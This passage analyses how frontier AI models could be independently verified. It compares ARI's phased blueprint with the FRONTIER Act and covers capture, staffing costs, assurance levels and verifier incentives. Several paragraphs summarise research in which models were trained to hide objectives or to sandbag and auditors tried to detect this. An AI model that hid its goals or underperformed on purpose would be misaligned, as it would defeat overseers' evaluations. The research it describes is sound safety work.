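ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but doesn't say which releases it means. Sexton makes the narrower complaint that release decisions are ad hoc, which the public record supports better. The only well-documented order is the June directive against Fable 5, which also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5. Fable 5 was already available, so even this order didn't strictly block a release.

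Informal pressure would leave fewer traces. In July, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the lack of transparency in recent government moves to influence releases, and that civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated. This makes ARI's claim more plausible but doesn't show that the interventions were regular.

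Officially, the administration says developers take part in testing by choice. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) confirms that a company faces no legally enforceable penalty for departing from the process in the June executive order. But after what happened to Fable 5, a developer might not feel free to refuse a request to wait for testers to finish.

A reasonable defence of the June directive is that a full public explanation of the way around Fable 5's safeguards might have helped attackers use it. But the government could have kept the method secret and still said how serious a weakness must be before it suspends a model. It could also have explained later what Anthropic had changed, which Sexton complains it never did. A commentator in Tech Policy Press's *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* also calls the order arbitrary.

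The evidence for calling the episode capture is weak. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials triggered the directive. Amazon develops its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had conflicting interests, and it may simply have been reporting a danger. The directive was also a single decision, and the White House had its own quarrel with Anthropic. Political favouritism better describes the suspicion, though nobody has proved that either.

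Legal limits can curb overly harsh decisions. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of severe harm. Leniency is harder to challenge because there is usually no order for a court to review. If a White House that wanted faster launches told examiners to stop asking about Northgate's cancelled test, the public might never hear of it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the White House accord in September signalled no government regulation for now. Officials at a testing agency would infer from this what their superiors preferred, even without an instruction.

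### When developers support the rules

An industry has less need to influence examiners if it can influence the standards they apply, because even an honest examiner who enforces a weak standard will reach the result the industry wanted.

Developers are now asking for some of the rules they would have to follow. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessments. Broadband Breakfast says Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents this convergence as a sign that the verifier model is gaining acceptance. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, sees it as an attempt at regulatory capture, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory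 Capture* (2026). He also claims that METR isn't independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

The Townhall column also argues that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large developer can absorb easily but a startup can't. It wrongly says that Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first major funding round. Jaan Tallinn led it, and Moskovitz took part. Shared donors are a fair reason to ask questions about an evaluator, but they don't show that the evaluator changed a result.

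The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) makes a more careful version of the criticism. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Miranda Bogen and two co-authors, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Broadband Breakfast reports that the paper warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competitors. CDT also worries that industry proposals focus on catastrophes and may neglect civil rights.

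One of CDT's examples is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. CDT thinks the law was too narrow to change much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 that had published an audit. The law gave employers wide discretion to decide whether it applied to them, so the low number doesn't show how many were breaking it. A frontier developer could similarly welcome an audit law whose definitions excluded the models it least wanted audited.

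The simplest moat argument, that compliance costs protect large companies from startups, doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act well, because the Act's size thresholds exempt startups from both the licensed verifier and the yearly audit. A company just reaching the spending threshold for needing a verifier would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI. If a verifier charged it $20 million a year, that would add about 0.6% to its AI spending.

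A shortage of verifiers could still protect established developers from competition. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuse on X, describes a hypothetical city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. If established developers had already booked all the competent verifiers, a growing rival might have to wait for one just as it crossed the threshold. The shortage would matter even if nobody had designed the rule to exclude anyone.

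Supporters of the bill can reply that industry approval doesn't show a rule is weak. A careful developer that already pays for outside tests has good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. It may also want the public to trust AI, or prefer one federal rule to many state ones. In the late 1980s, the chemical company DuPont supported international limits on the gases that damage the ozone layer. It expected to do well selling substitutes, but the limits still worked. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's similar point that even beneficial safety rules, such as drug trials, can favour large companies that cope more easily with the costs.

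A company can also support a law while trying to weaken it. Large American meatpackers accepted federal inspection in 1906 because it would reassure foreign buyers, but they defeated proposals to make them pay for it and print dates on their cans. The provisions a developer wants changed are therefore more informative than whether it endorses a bill. OpenAI's support for "parts" of the FRONTIER Act leaves its view of the rest unclear. A bill that added a modest audit but overrode stricter state requirements could leave developers with fewer obligations than before.

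Developers would have a legitimate reason to contribute to technical standards because they know the most about their models. ARI would let them give input but require the regulator to write the standards using its own judgement, instead of copying or averaging industry practice. Developers could still end up deciding what the standards cover if the regulator had too few experts to notice which tests they had left out of their proposals.

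### Can verifiers capture their accreditor?

Verifiers will have their own political interests. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. A new evaluation group chose Sen. McNerney, who wrote California's verifier law, to close its launch event. The signatories may well be right that such standards would protect the public, but Stigler's prediction about entry covers occupations as well as industries. Verifiers who get licences early could push for requirements that later applicants would struggle to meet.

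Credit rating agencies are a cautionary example of government accreditation. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to recognize certain agencies, whose ratings then counted under financial rules. Over the next 25 years it recognized only four more firms, and mergers had brought the total back to three by the end of 2000. For most of this time it had no published criteria for recognition. The recognized agencies would have wanted entry to be limited, but that alone doesn't prove they had persuaded the SEC to limit it. The SEC may just have been cautious about approving unknown firms. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* stresses that government recognition didn't stop these agencies from giving disastrous ratings before 2008.

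An AI accreditor could also go wrong in the opposite direction, becoming lenient mainly because it wants its own programme to succeed. Suppose Congress gives it a year to create a working market, and only one of six applicants is good enough. Rejecting the other five would look like failure, so the accreditor might approve three of them and hope they improve. Developers that wanted more verifiers to choose from would be happy to encourage this. Once developers depended on those verifiers to meet their legal deadlines, revoking a licence would disrupt the whole industry.

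### Would two examiners be harder to capture?

Having two examiners makes it harder to suppress a finding, because anyone trying to do so has to influence both. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed the theory in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). When each regulator has only part of the information about a company, each has less power to do it favours, and the company gains less from winning over either one. ARI's plan uses a simpler form of this idea in its later phases, when two examiners would assess each type of risk and the regulator would investigate any marked difference between their findings.

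The benefit of having two examiners depends on how independently they fail. Suppose each has a 20% chance of overlooking or softening a serious problem. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 4%. Now suppose each examiner's total risk is still 20%, but this includes a 10% chance that something compromises both at once, such as false records or an order from the White House. If their failures are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both fail rises to about 11%.

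Government examiners and private verifiers would share several of these risks. They might hire from the same small group of experts and use the same tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, a political appointee in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. CAISI is in the same department, so one administration could pressure both. Each might also do less because it assumed the other was being thorough. Silicon Valley Bank had two examiners, the Fed and California's financial regulator, and neither made it fix its problems in time. California's regulator later admitted that it had also been slow to press the bank.

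A second examiner also needs its own right of access. The Office of Thrift Supervision was the main regulator of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail. A Senate investigation found that the bank's fees provided 12–15% of the office's revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insured the bank's deposits and stood to lose money if it failed, wanted to examine it more closely but needed the office's cooperation, and the office resisted. The two agencies argued over the bank's rating for months in 2008, and the office gave way only days before the collapse.

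The rotating bank examiners are a better model for a second examiner. State and federal officials answered to different governments and inspected the banks for themselves, and their disagreements exposed leniency that neither set of ratings would have revealed alone. An AI version would need two bodies that could each demand original records and run their own tests. If Northgate gave both the same filtered logs, their agreement would be little more informative than one examiner's opinion, though the public would probably find it more convincing.

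## Which work could private verifiers take over, and when?

ARI would bring in private verifiers mainly because government examiners may not have time for all the work. It expects the constraint to be "one of volume, not competence". In future, there may be more developers, more modified versions of each model, more types of risk, and more points in a model's life when someone should check it. ARI thinks the government can keep enough expertise to lead the work, but probably can't examine every developer continuously on every risk.

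Brundage and colleagues are less confident in the government's competence. They think most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt when models change, so they want private auditors to do most of the work under public oversight. They also like the idea of dividing power over AI between several institutions. The government needs verifiers from the start if they are right about competence, but if ARI is right, it can wait until its own examiners are close to falling behind.

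### How many examiners would the government need?

ARI gives no staffing estimate, so these numbers are invented. Suppose examiners check each of five developers on ARI's five types of risk, twice a year on a schedule and again at each of four releases.

*5 developers × 5 risk areas × (2 scheduled examinations + 4 releases) = 150 examinations a year*

If each examination takes six people four weeks, that is 24 person-weeks. An examiner works about 46 weeks a year.

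*150 examinations × 24 person-weeks ÷ 46 weeks ≈ 78 examiners*

With ten developers, the government would need about 157 examiners. The estimate multiplies the number of developers, releases per developer and types of risk, so it rises quickly when several of these grow at once. Ten developers with eight releases each and a sixth type of risk would need about 313 examiners, four times the starting number.

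The estimate of 78 may be too high, because inspectors who read a developer's launch records once can use what they learn for all five types of risk. But it leaves out managers, the engineers who build the tests, and extra examinations after an incident. It also treats examiners as interchangeable. Seventy-eight people is only about 16 for each type of risk, and a biologist can't help much if three launches in the same month overload the cyber team.

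### Budgets and pay

If each examiner cost $300,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, 78 examiners would cost about $23 million and 157 about $47 million. CAISI's $10 million would pay for 33 and leave nothing for its other work. CAISI has also been losing people, according to ABC News, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three of its senior officials out of the agency. However, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House panel approved a bill to authorize CAISI's funding.

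Britain already spends enough to employ this many examiners. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the UK AI Security Institute's budget at about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, although many do research instead of testing models for release.

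Hiring the right people may be harder than finding the money. The standard American federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, while Anthropic and OpenAI have commonly advertised salaries above $300,000, plus shares, for experienced researchers. Some experts will accept less for public service, and the UK institute built its team while advertising technical jobs at up to about £145,000. ARI suggests housing examiners in a body with the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. Even at $600,000 each, 78 examiners would cost about $47 million a year, less than half the annual funding the June draft bill would have authorized for CAISI.

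The volume of work doesn't by itself rule out an all-government system, at least while there are only about five developers. Handing the work to private verifiers doesn't create new experts either. If an examination takes government examiners 24 person-weeks, it would take verifiers roughly as long, and they would recruit from the same small group of people as the government.

Verifiers could still ease the shortage somewhat, because they can pay more and hire people the government can't easily employ, such as foreign citizens. Brundage and colleagues suggest training professors and graduate students to work on audits part-time. This would enlarge the pool of auditors, but an agency with flexible hiring rules could also hire some of these academics as consultants.

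### The verifiers that exist now

No federally licensed verifiers exist yet, but several private organizations, including METR, already test frontier models. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who use or test them, Irregular tests hacking ability, and SecureBio works on biological risks. These organizations are small. METR and Apollo each had only a few dozen staff in 2025, so neither could have supplied the 78 examiners alone.

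Larger companies might join them. Brundage and colleagues expect law firms, accounting firms and companies that test computer security to take on parts of the work. A big accounting firm could easily find 78 people to read records, but few of them would recognize a badly designed test of a model's biological knowledge. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose teams from several organizations, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole report.

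Verifiers can also do less than their staff numbers suggest, because developers decide what to show them. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the same access to models as ordinary customers, though a few got early or deeper access. Evaluators mostly tested models and focused much less on how companies made decisions. Developers often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back, and some didn't name the evaluators they had used. A law that gave verifiers a right of access could fix much of this, even if they hired no more experts.

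Such a law wouldn't give private verifiers security clearances. In the United States, a company generally can't apply for a clearance on its own. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company for work that requires access to classified material. Verifiers would therefore struggle to prepare for classified work until the government had decided to use them.

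### Four levels of assurance

Whether there are enough verifiers depends on how thorough their examinations must be. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can justify. The table applies them to Northgate, the hypothetical developer whose finished model solved 31 dangerous biology problems after a manager cancelled the promised test.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might establish about Northgate | What could still escape | Estimated cost |
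|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of one system, some internal documents | The finished model can solve 31 problems | The cancelled test, if no document mentions it; models outside the audit; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews, partial access to the model's internals | Northgate never ran its second test, because a manager cancelled it | Problems in records nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
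| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | The model crossed the threshold and staff kept using it, soon after this happened | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware, records that resist tampering | The same facts, even if Northgate had tried to forge its records | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

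The costs are Brundage and colleagues' own estimates and are very uncertain. They want every frontier system to get at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if developers and auditors agreed on standard methods and on how to protect trade secrets. Progress since then has been uneven. METR's investigation at OpenAI in August used internal records that might never be available in an AAL-1 audit, but it lasted six days instead of months. Brundage and colleagues gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, both only if large investments began soon.

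An AAL-1 audit isn't enough to establish whether a company complies, because the auditor largely trusts what the company says and may miss a gap between its documents and its practice. Northgate's violation was a gap of this kind. A verifier checking compliance therefore needs to reach at least AAL-2, and no organization appears to have published a complete audit at that level.

More thorough examinations would also need more people. Suppose each of the 50 scheduled examinations in the earlier calculation took six people twelve weeks, which is closer to AAL-2, and the 100 release checks took the same staff time as before. The total would rise from 78 examiners to about 130. This supports ARI's worry about volume, but private verifiers would face the same problem as the government.

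### The three phases of ARI's plan

ARI would introduce verifiers gradually:

- In phase one, the government conducts every examination.
- In phase two, the government and one accredited verifier both examine each developer in each risk area. The developer selects the verifier.
- In phase three, two accredited verifiers examine each developer in each risk area. The developer selects one and the government assigns the other.

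Each risk area can move at its own pace, so work on cyberattacks might be in phase three while work on biological weapons is still in phase one. Work shifts to private verifiers only in areas where an official named in the law, such as the Secretary of Commerce, certifies that accredited verifiers have enough capacity. Verifiers are accredited separately for each risk area, so a developer may need several to cover all five.

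Verifiers would check only compliance, and the government alone would judge adequacy. The government would also keep the examinations that follow an incident, settle disagreements between examiners, develop standards for new and disputed capabilities, and inspect the verifiers' work. It would do some of the examinations in every risk area in every phase, though ARI doesn't say what share. Officials who stopped doing examinations would soon lose the ability to repeat a verifier's work or notice that it was poor.

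If the problem is the volume of work, the plan is slow to solve it. The government's workload grows in phase two, because its examiners do everything they did before and also supervise the verifiers. If compliance takes up half of the government's original work, or 39 of its 78 examiners, and the government repeats a fifth of that work in phase three, the repeated work would take about eight examiners.

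| | Government examiners | Verifiers' examiners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| Phase two | 78 | 39 | 117 |
| Phase three | 47 | 78 | 125 |

On these assumptions, the government would eventually need about 40% fewer examiners, but the country as a whole would need 60% more, not counting the officials who supervise the verifiers. The arrangement is therefore poorly suited to relieving a shortage of experts. The duplication makes more sense as a way to get second opinions, and phase two as a trial in which officials can compare verifiers' findings with their own.

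ARI admits that a good market may never emerge, but its plan would still work if every risk area stayed in phase one. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the government would review the handover of compliance work before then.

### What could "fixed criteria" measure?

ARI wants the official to certify capacity against "fixed criteria" but doesn't specify them. Several firms might already qualify if the criteria required only AAL-1, but perhaps none would if they required AAL-3. An official under pressure to open the market could choose the lower standard, while an agency protecting its budget could keep finding reasons to wait. Congress could limit both risks by requiring the criteria to be public before anyone applies.

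One measure of a verifier is how often it agrees with government examiners. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat an audit with equal access. But a simple percentage of agreement would be misleading. Suppose the government finds violations in three of 30 releases. A verifier that approved all 30 without examining them would agree with the government 90% of the time and miss all three violations.

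A better test is to count how many of the government's findings the verifier also made without seeing them first, and then investigate the disagreements, since the verifier will sometimes be right. But three violations are too few to judge anyone by, and the two sides won't produce many comparisons until phase two. Agreement could therefore help decide when to move from phase two to phase three, but it would be of little use in deciding who gets into phase two.

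To test verifiers, the government could plant faults and see who finds them. It might build a fictional developer's records, with one test missing and another dated wrongly, or train a model to hide a dangerous ability. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the goal. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A test of verifiers would therefore have to give them the same access they would have in a real examination.

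The government should also try the test on its own examiners first, because a verifier that fails it may be no worse than they are. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, including researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a contest in which one team trained models to do worse than they could and another tried to pick them out. The second team couldn't do so reliably.

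A test with few planted faults would let some weak verifiers pass by luck. If the pass mark is 80% and the test has ten faults, a verifier that finds 60% of faults on average has about a 17% chance of passing. With 30 faults, that chance falls below 2%, while a verifier that finds 90% on average still passes about 97% of the time. But preparing 30 convincing faults in each risk area would be a lot of work, and the government would have to replace them whenever they leaked.

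The official would also have to count independent firms. Phase three needs at least two in each risk area, and with exactly two, the system would stop if either lost its accreditation. Electricity grid operators plan for the sudden loss of their largest power station, and the official could likewise require enough capacity to cover a risk area without its largest verifier. Firms that share a key subcontractor should probably count as one.

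Finally, the official could check each verifier's clearances and security. Cleared staff and secure rooms are easy to count, but having them doesn't show that a firm can protect secrets. A thief used METR's stolen credentials for three weeks and took only computing credits. A verifier with access to several developers' unreleased models would be a much more attractive target, so before accrediting applicants, the government could hire hackers to try to break into their systems.

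### Starting with a single verifier

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act sets a much lower threshold for starting private verification. Very large developers must retain a verifier within one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". Licensing a single firm with room for one client would therefore start the one-year period for all these developers. If no firm earned a licence, the requirement would never take effect.

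Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. The licensing rules would be due by late August. If the first verifier got its licence on 1 January 2028, every company that was already a very large developer would need a verifier by 1 January 2029. The Government Accountability Office's first report on the market would be due ten months before that deadline. If the office found only two good verifiers for five developers, Congress would have some warning, but the report alone wouldn't move the deadline.

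The yearly compliance audits, which don't need a licensed firm, would start even earlier, a year after enactment. The bill thus sets the loosest conditions for compliance work. That is the only work ARI would ever delegate, and only after an official had certified that there were enough verifiers.

The best argument for the bill's approach is that a market may never form unless developers have to buy verification. A verifier with 15 biology examiners at $400,000 each would spend $6 million a year on them. If it earned $450,000 per examination, the middle of the estimate for AAL-1, it would need about 13 examinations a year to cover that cost. In ARI's phase one, the law doesn't guarantee it any. It would have to hire the staff and then wait for an official to decide that there was enough capacity, and few firms could afford to do that before they had customers.

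Investors have funded this field without guaranteed demand. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, when no American law required outside tests of frontier models. But developers chose to buy its services, and examinations they don't want may be harder to sell. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the market alone will create enough demand for audits. Some developers have few business customers to reassure, and Safe Superintelligence, a company that wants to build highly capable AI, has put off selling products.

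Guaranteed demand wouldn't necessarily produce much competition. If five developers each had six examinations a year in each risk area, each area would need 30 examinations, enough work for about two firms like the biology verifier. In phase three, when two verifiers would examine each developer, there might be room for four. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking for more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. A fixed starting date risks this if the number of competent verifiers grows more slowly than Congress expected.

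The government could reduce the problem by buying examinations itself during phase one. ARI would already let the regulator hire an accredited verifier to look into a developer's reports on automated research. At the same price, ten trial examinations in each of the five risk areas would cost about $22.5 million a year, nearly as much as employing all 78 government examiners. Beginning with one or two areas would cost less. Brundage and colleagues suggest that government agencies could also create demand by buying AI for uses such as health and defence only from developers that had passed an audit. Illinois will add some demand when its compliance audits begin in 2028.

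### From launch records to nuclear secrets

The risk areas differ greatly in how soon verifiers could help.

| Work | Need for classified knowledge | Private capacity now |
|---|---|---|
| Records and governance | Rare | Many experienced investigators, but few who understand AI development |
| Cyberattacks | Mainly for the methods of foreign governments | A large security-testing industry and a few AI specialists |
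| Automated research and loss of control | Rare | A few specialists, whose methods are still changing quickly |
| Large-scale manipulation | Sometimes, to recognize foreign operations | Mostly academic researchers |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Sometimes | Very few specialists |
| Nuclear weapons | Usually | Very little outside the government and its contractors |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for keeping the work in government. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design a nuclear weapon is generally secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. If a private verifier got a model to produce a workable design, its own staff might therefore have no right to read it. The verifier would also need someone who knew real designs to tell whether the model's design would work.

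Even here, the government can sometimes hand over a test without revealing the secrets behind it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a list of warning signs of dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The list was sensitive but not classified, so Anthropic's engineers could use it to build a filter. A private verifier could use a similar list to check whether such a filter works, while government scientists test what the model knows.

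In biology, much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers, so a verifier without clearances could do much of the testing. It would still have to keep its questions and answers secret, since a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may itself contain useful instructions. Hacking tests are easier to divide between private verifiers and the government. Companies have long paid outsiders to break into their networks, and those testers could examine most of a model's hacking abilities, while the NSA checked for methods that only governments use.

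Private verifiers could probably start by reading launch records and interviewing managers, because this work requires access to the fewest secrets. They would need help from AI engineers, but they could discover that a manager cancelled a test without knowing any biology. ARI's certification by risk area doesn't suit this work very well, because a manager who cancels safety tests to meet a launch date is a problem in all five areas. The regulator could make records and governance a separate category and open it to verifiers first.

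## How should verifiers be chosen, paid and supervised?

A competent verifier can still be lenient if it expects to lose less money that way. In the earlier example, an honest report on Northgate raised Tern's risk of losing $50 million in fees by 40 percentage points, an expected cost of $20 million. A lenient report put Tern's $100 million licence at risk, at an expected cost of $10 million. Lawmakers can change this result by reducing the expected cost of an honest report or raising that of a lenient one.

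### Weakening the developer's hold

If the government assigns verifiers, Northgate can't replace Tern after a bad report. Tern then no longer loses $20 million by being honest, and honesty is more profitable than leniency even when the accreditor catches only 10% of lenient reports. But Tern now depends on whoever assigns the work, and officials who want quick launches could send it fewer assignments. A random draw among qualified verifiers, as in the Gujarat trial, would prevent that, but a mediocre firm would then get as many clients as an excellent one.

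Northgate could still reward Tern in other ways, such as by hiring it as a consultant. About half of what Arthur Andersen earned from Enron in 2000 came from consulting, and Congress later barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. ARI doesn't list such a ban among its safeguards. An AI law would probably need one, because advising a developer on safety might pay better than checking it.

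ARI would have developers pay all examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. This stops a developer from bargaining the fee down or delaying payment to a verifier it dislikes. But the fund does little on its own if Northgate can still choose which firm it pays. The regulator also has to set the right fee, because verifiers will do less thorough work if it pays too little. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. A fund could also help them by buying the computing that some now get free from developers.

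A cap on the share of income a verifier can get from any one client makes it less dependent on each. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, but with so few developers it could hardly be strict. A firm that only verifies frontier developers, and earns the same from all five, gets 20% of its income from each. A 25% cap would require at least four clients, so two such firms could both comply only if at least three of the five developers hired both. A big accounting firm would meet the cap easily, but as Andersen's partners showed, the person who signs the report may depend on one client even when the firm doesn't. The verifier could reduce that dependence by not tying its examiners' pay to keeping clients.

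Rotation limits how long a verifier can keep a client. Suppose Tern's $50 million consists of $10 million a year for five years, after which it must leave. In the last year, an honest report puts only $10 million at risk and has an expected cost of $4 million, so Tern is better off financially if it reports honestly. In the first year, the full $50 million is still at risk, so rotation hardly changes Tern's incentives. A five-year contract that Northgate couldn't cancel would protect Tern from the start.

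Rotation also brings in a new team that will see Tern's old work but has to spend months learning how Northgate operates. If there are only two verifiers, they may swap clients and avoid embarrassing each other. American law requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate every five years, while EU law generally requires the whole firm to leave after ten. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and its auditors still filed false reports. ARI would rotate government examination teams too.

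These rules don't stop an examiner from going easy on Northgate because she hopes to work there. ARI would restrict moves between developers and the people who examine them, whether those people work for a verifier or the government. But good candidates may refuse to become examiners if the restrictions close off most of the industry to them. Congress could reduce this problem by making an examiner wait a year before joining a developer she has examined, while leaving her free to join its rivals. Examiners recruited from developers should also sell any shares in their old employer and not take part in examining it for a while.

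### Catching more lenient reports

Back-checks raise the chance of catching a lenient verifier. If they raise it from 10% to 25%, leniency no longer pays for Tern:

*cost of leniency: 25% × $100 million = $25 million*

*cost of honesty: 40% × $50 million = $20 million*

Suppose Tern already has a 10% chance of exposure through whistleblowers and accidents, and a repeat examination catches a softened finding 60% of the time. The accreditor would have to repeat about 28% of examinations to raise Tern's total chance of exposure to 25%. If verifiers did all 150 yearly examinations in the earlier staffing estimate, the accreditor would have to repeat 42 a year, which would take about 22 full-time examiners.

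A back-check also needs evidence from the time of the original examination, because the developer may have changed or retired the model since. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers and developers to keep each report and its supporting materials for five years. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that the bill still doesn't require contemporaneous records. If Northgate never recorded why a manager cancelled a test, even a complete archive of Tern's work won't contain the reason.

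In a double examination, two verifiers do the same job separately. If each misses a fault 30% of the time, both miss it only 9% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 30% of the time when they share methods. At 30%, the developer pays for a second examination that catches nothing the first missed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that outsiders who apply their own methods can test whether a developer's safety conclusions are sound. That is also a reason to choose two verifiers that use different methods.

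Two verifiers also produce more false alarms than one. If each independently reports a nonexistent fault 10% of the time, at least one will do so 19% of the time, and someone has to decide which verifier is right. Under ARI's plan, the regulator would review the disagreement, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

This could deter Tern more than occasional back-checks do. If a second verifier finds the fault 70% of the time, and the review then exposes Tern's bad faith in half of those cases, Tern has a 35% chance of losing its licence. But verifiers might agree on their findings in advance to avoid differences, so each should file its report before seeing the other's.

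### Losing a licence

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licensing, while ARI relies more on rules about who chooses and pays the verifier.

| | FRONTIER Act | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of verifier | The developer chooses | The developer chooses; in the last phase the government assigns a second |
| Fees | The developer pays; the verifier reports its funding sources | Developers pay into a fund that the regulator runs |
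| Cap on income from one client | None in the bill | Yes, adjusted to the market's size |
| Rotation | None in the bill | Verifiers and government teams |
| Staff independence | Verifiers audit their own staff and leaders | Limits on job moves, for government examiners too |
| Checks on verifiers | The Under Secretary can order extra assessments | The government continuously inspects verifiers' work |
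| Loss of licence | Compulsory after any of six findings | The regulator can withdraw accreditation |
| Review of the market | Every year, by the Government Accountability Office | Before the plan expires, by the same office |

The Under Secretary could fill some of the gaps in the bill, because she must write conflict-of-interest rules that ensure "adequate independence" from the AI industry. A cap or a rotation rule would probably fit within that authority. Having the government assign verifiers probably wouldn't, because the bill requires developers to retain a verifier themselves. In its yearly report, the Government Accountability Office must recommend ways to make verifiers more independent, but the recommendations aren't binding.

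Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if she finds that:

- its plan for assessing developers is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence;
- models it verified have failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk;
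- new technology has made its methods obsolete; or
- it has failed to meet its duties under the bill.

A verifier can keep its licence after a model fails if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer didn't make. Tern gave an unfavourable opinion of Northgate's biology threshold, so it could keep its licence if the model later helped someone make a weapon. The rule rewards honesty, but it could also encourage verifiers to recommend every precaution they can think of.

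The last item on the list has no exception for small breaches, so a verifier that filed an urgent report a day after the seven-day deadline could apparently lose its licence. The bill's section on verification sets daily fines for developers but none for verifiers. The Under Secretary may therefore have to choose between revocation and a warning, unless her rules create smaller penalties.

Licences could also expire. An early version of California's SB 813 would have approved verifiers for renewable three-year terms, according to CalMatters' history of the bill. A weak verifier would then have to persuade the state to renew its licence, and the state could refuse without proving misconduct.

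### The accounting oversight board

ARI wants the regulator to supervise verifiers the way the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to replace a system in which accounting firms reviewed one another. The law also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the PCAOB's record is mainly evidence about back-checks.

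The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller firms once every three years (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*). Inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits, choosing most by risk and a few at random (Thomson Reuters, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). They read the auditors' working papers and question the audit team.

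The PCAOB counts an audit as seriously deficient if the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, even if the company's accounts were correct. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such deficiencies at the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient audits at the Big Four | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

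The rate is higher for many other audits. In 2025 it was about a third at each of the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, and Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports 66% for audits of brokerage firms. These rates aren't representative of all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones.

The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. In September, it published parts of two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). An AI accreditor could copy this penalty, which is much easier to use than revoking a verifier's accreditation.

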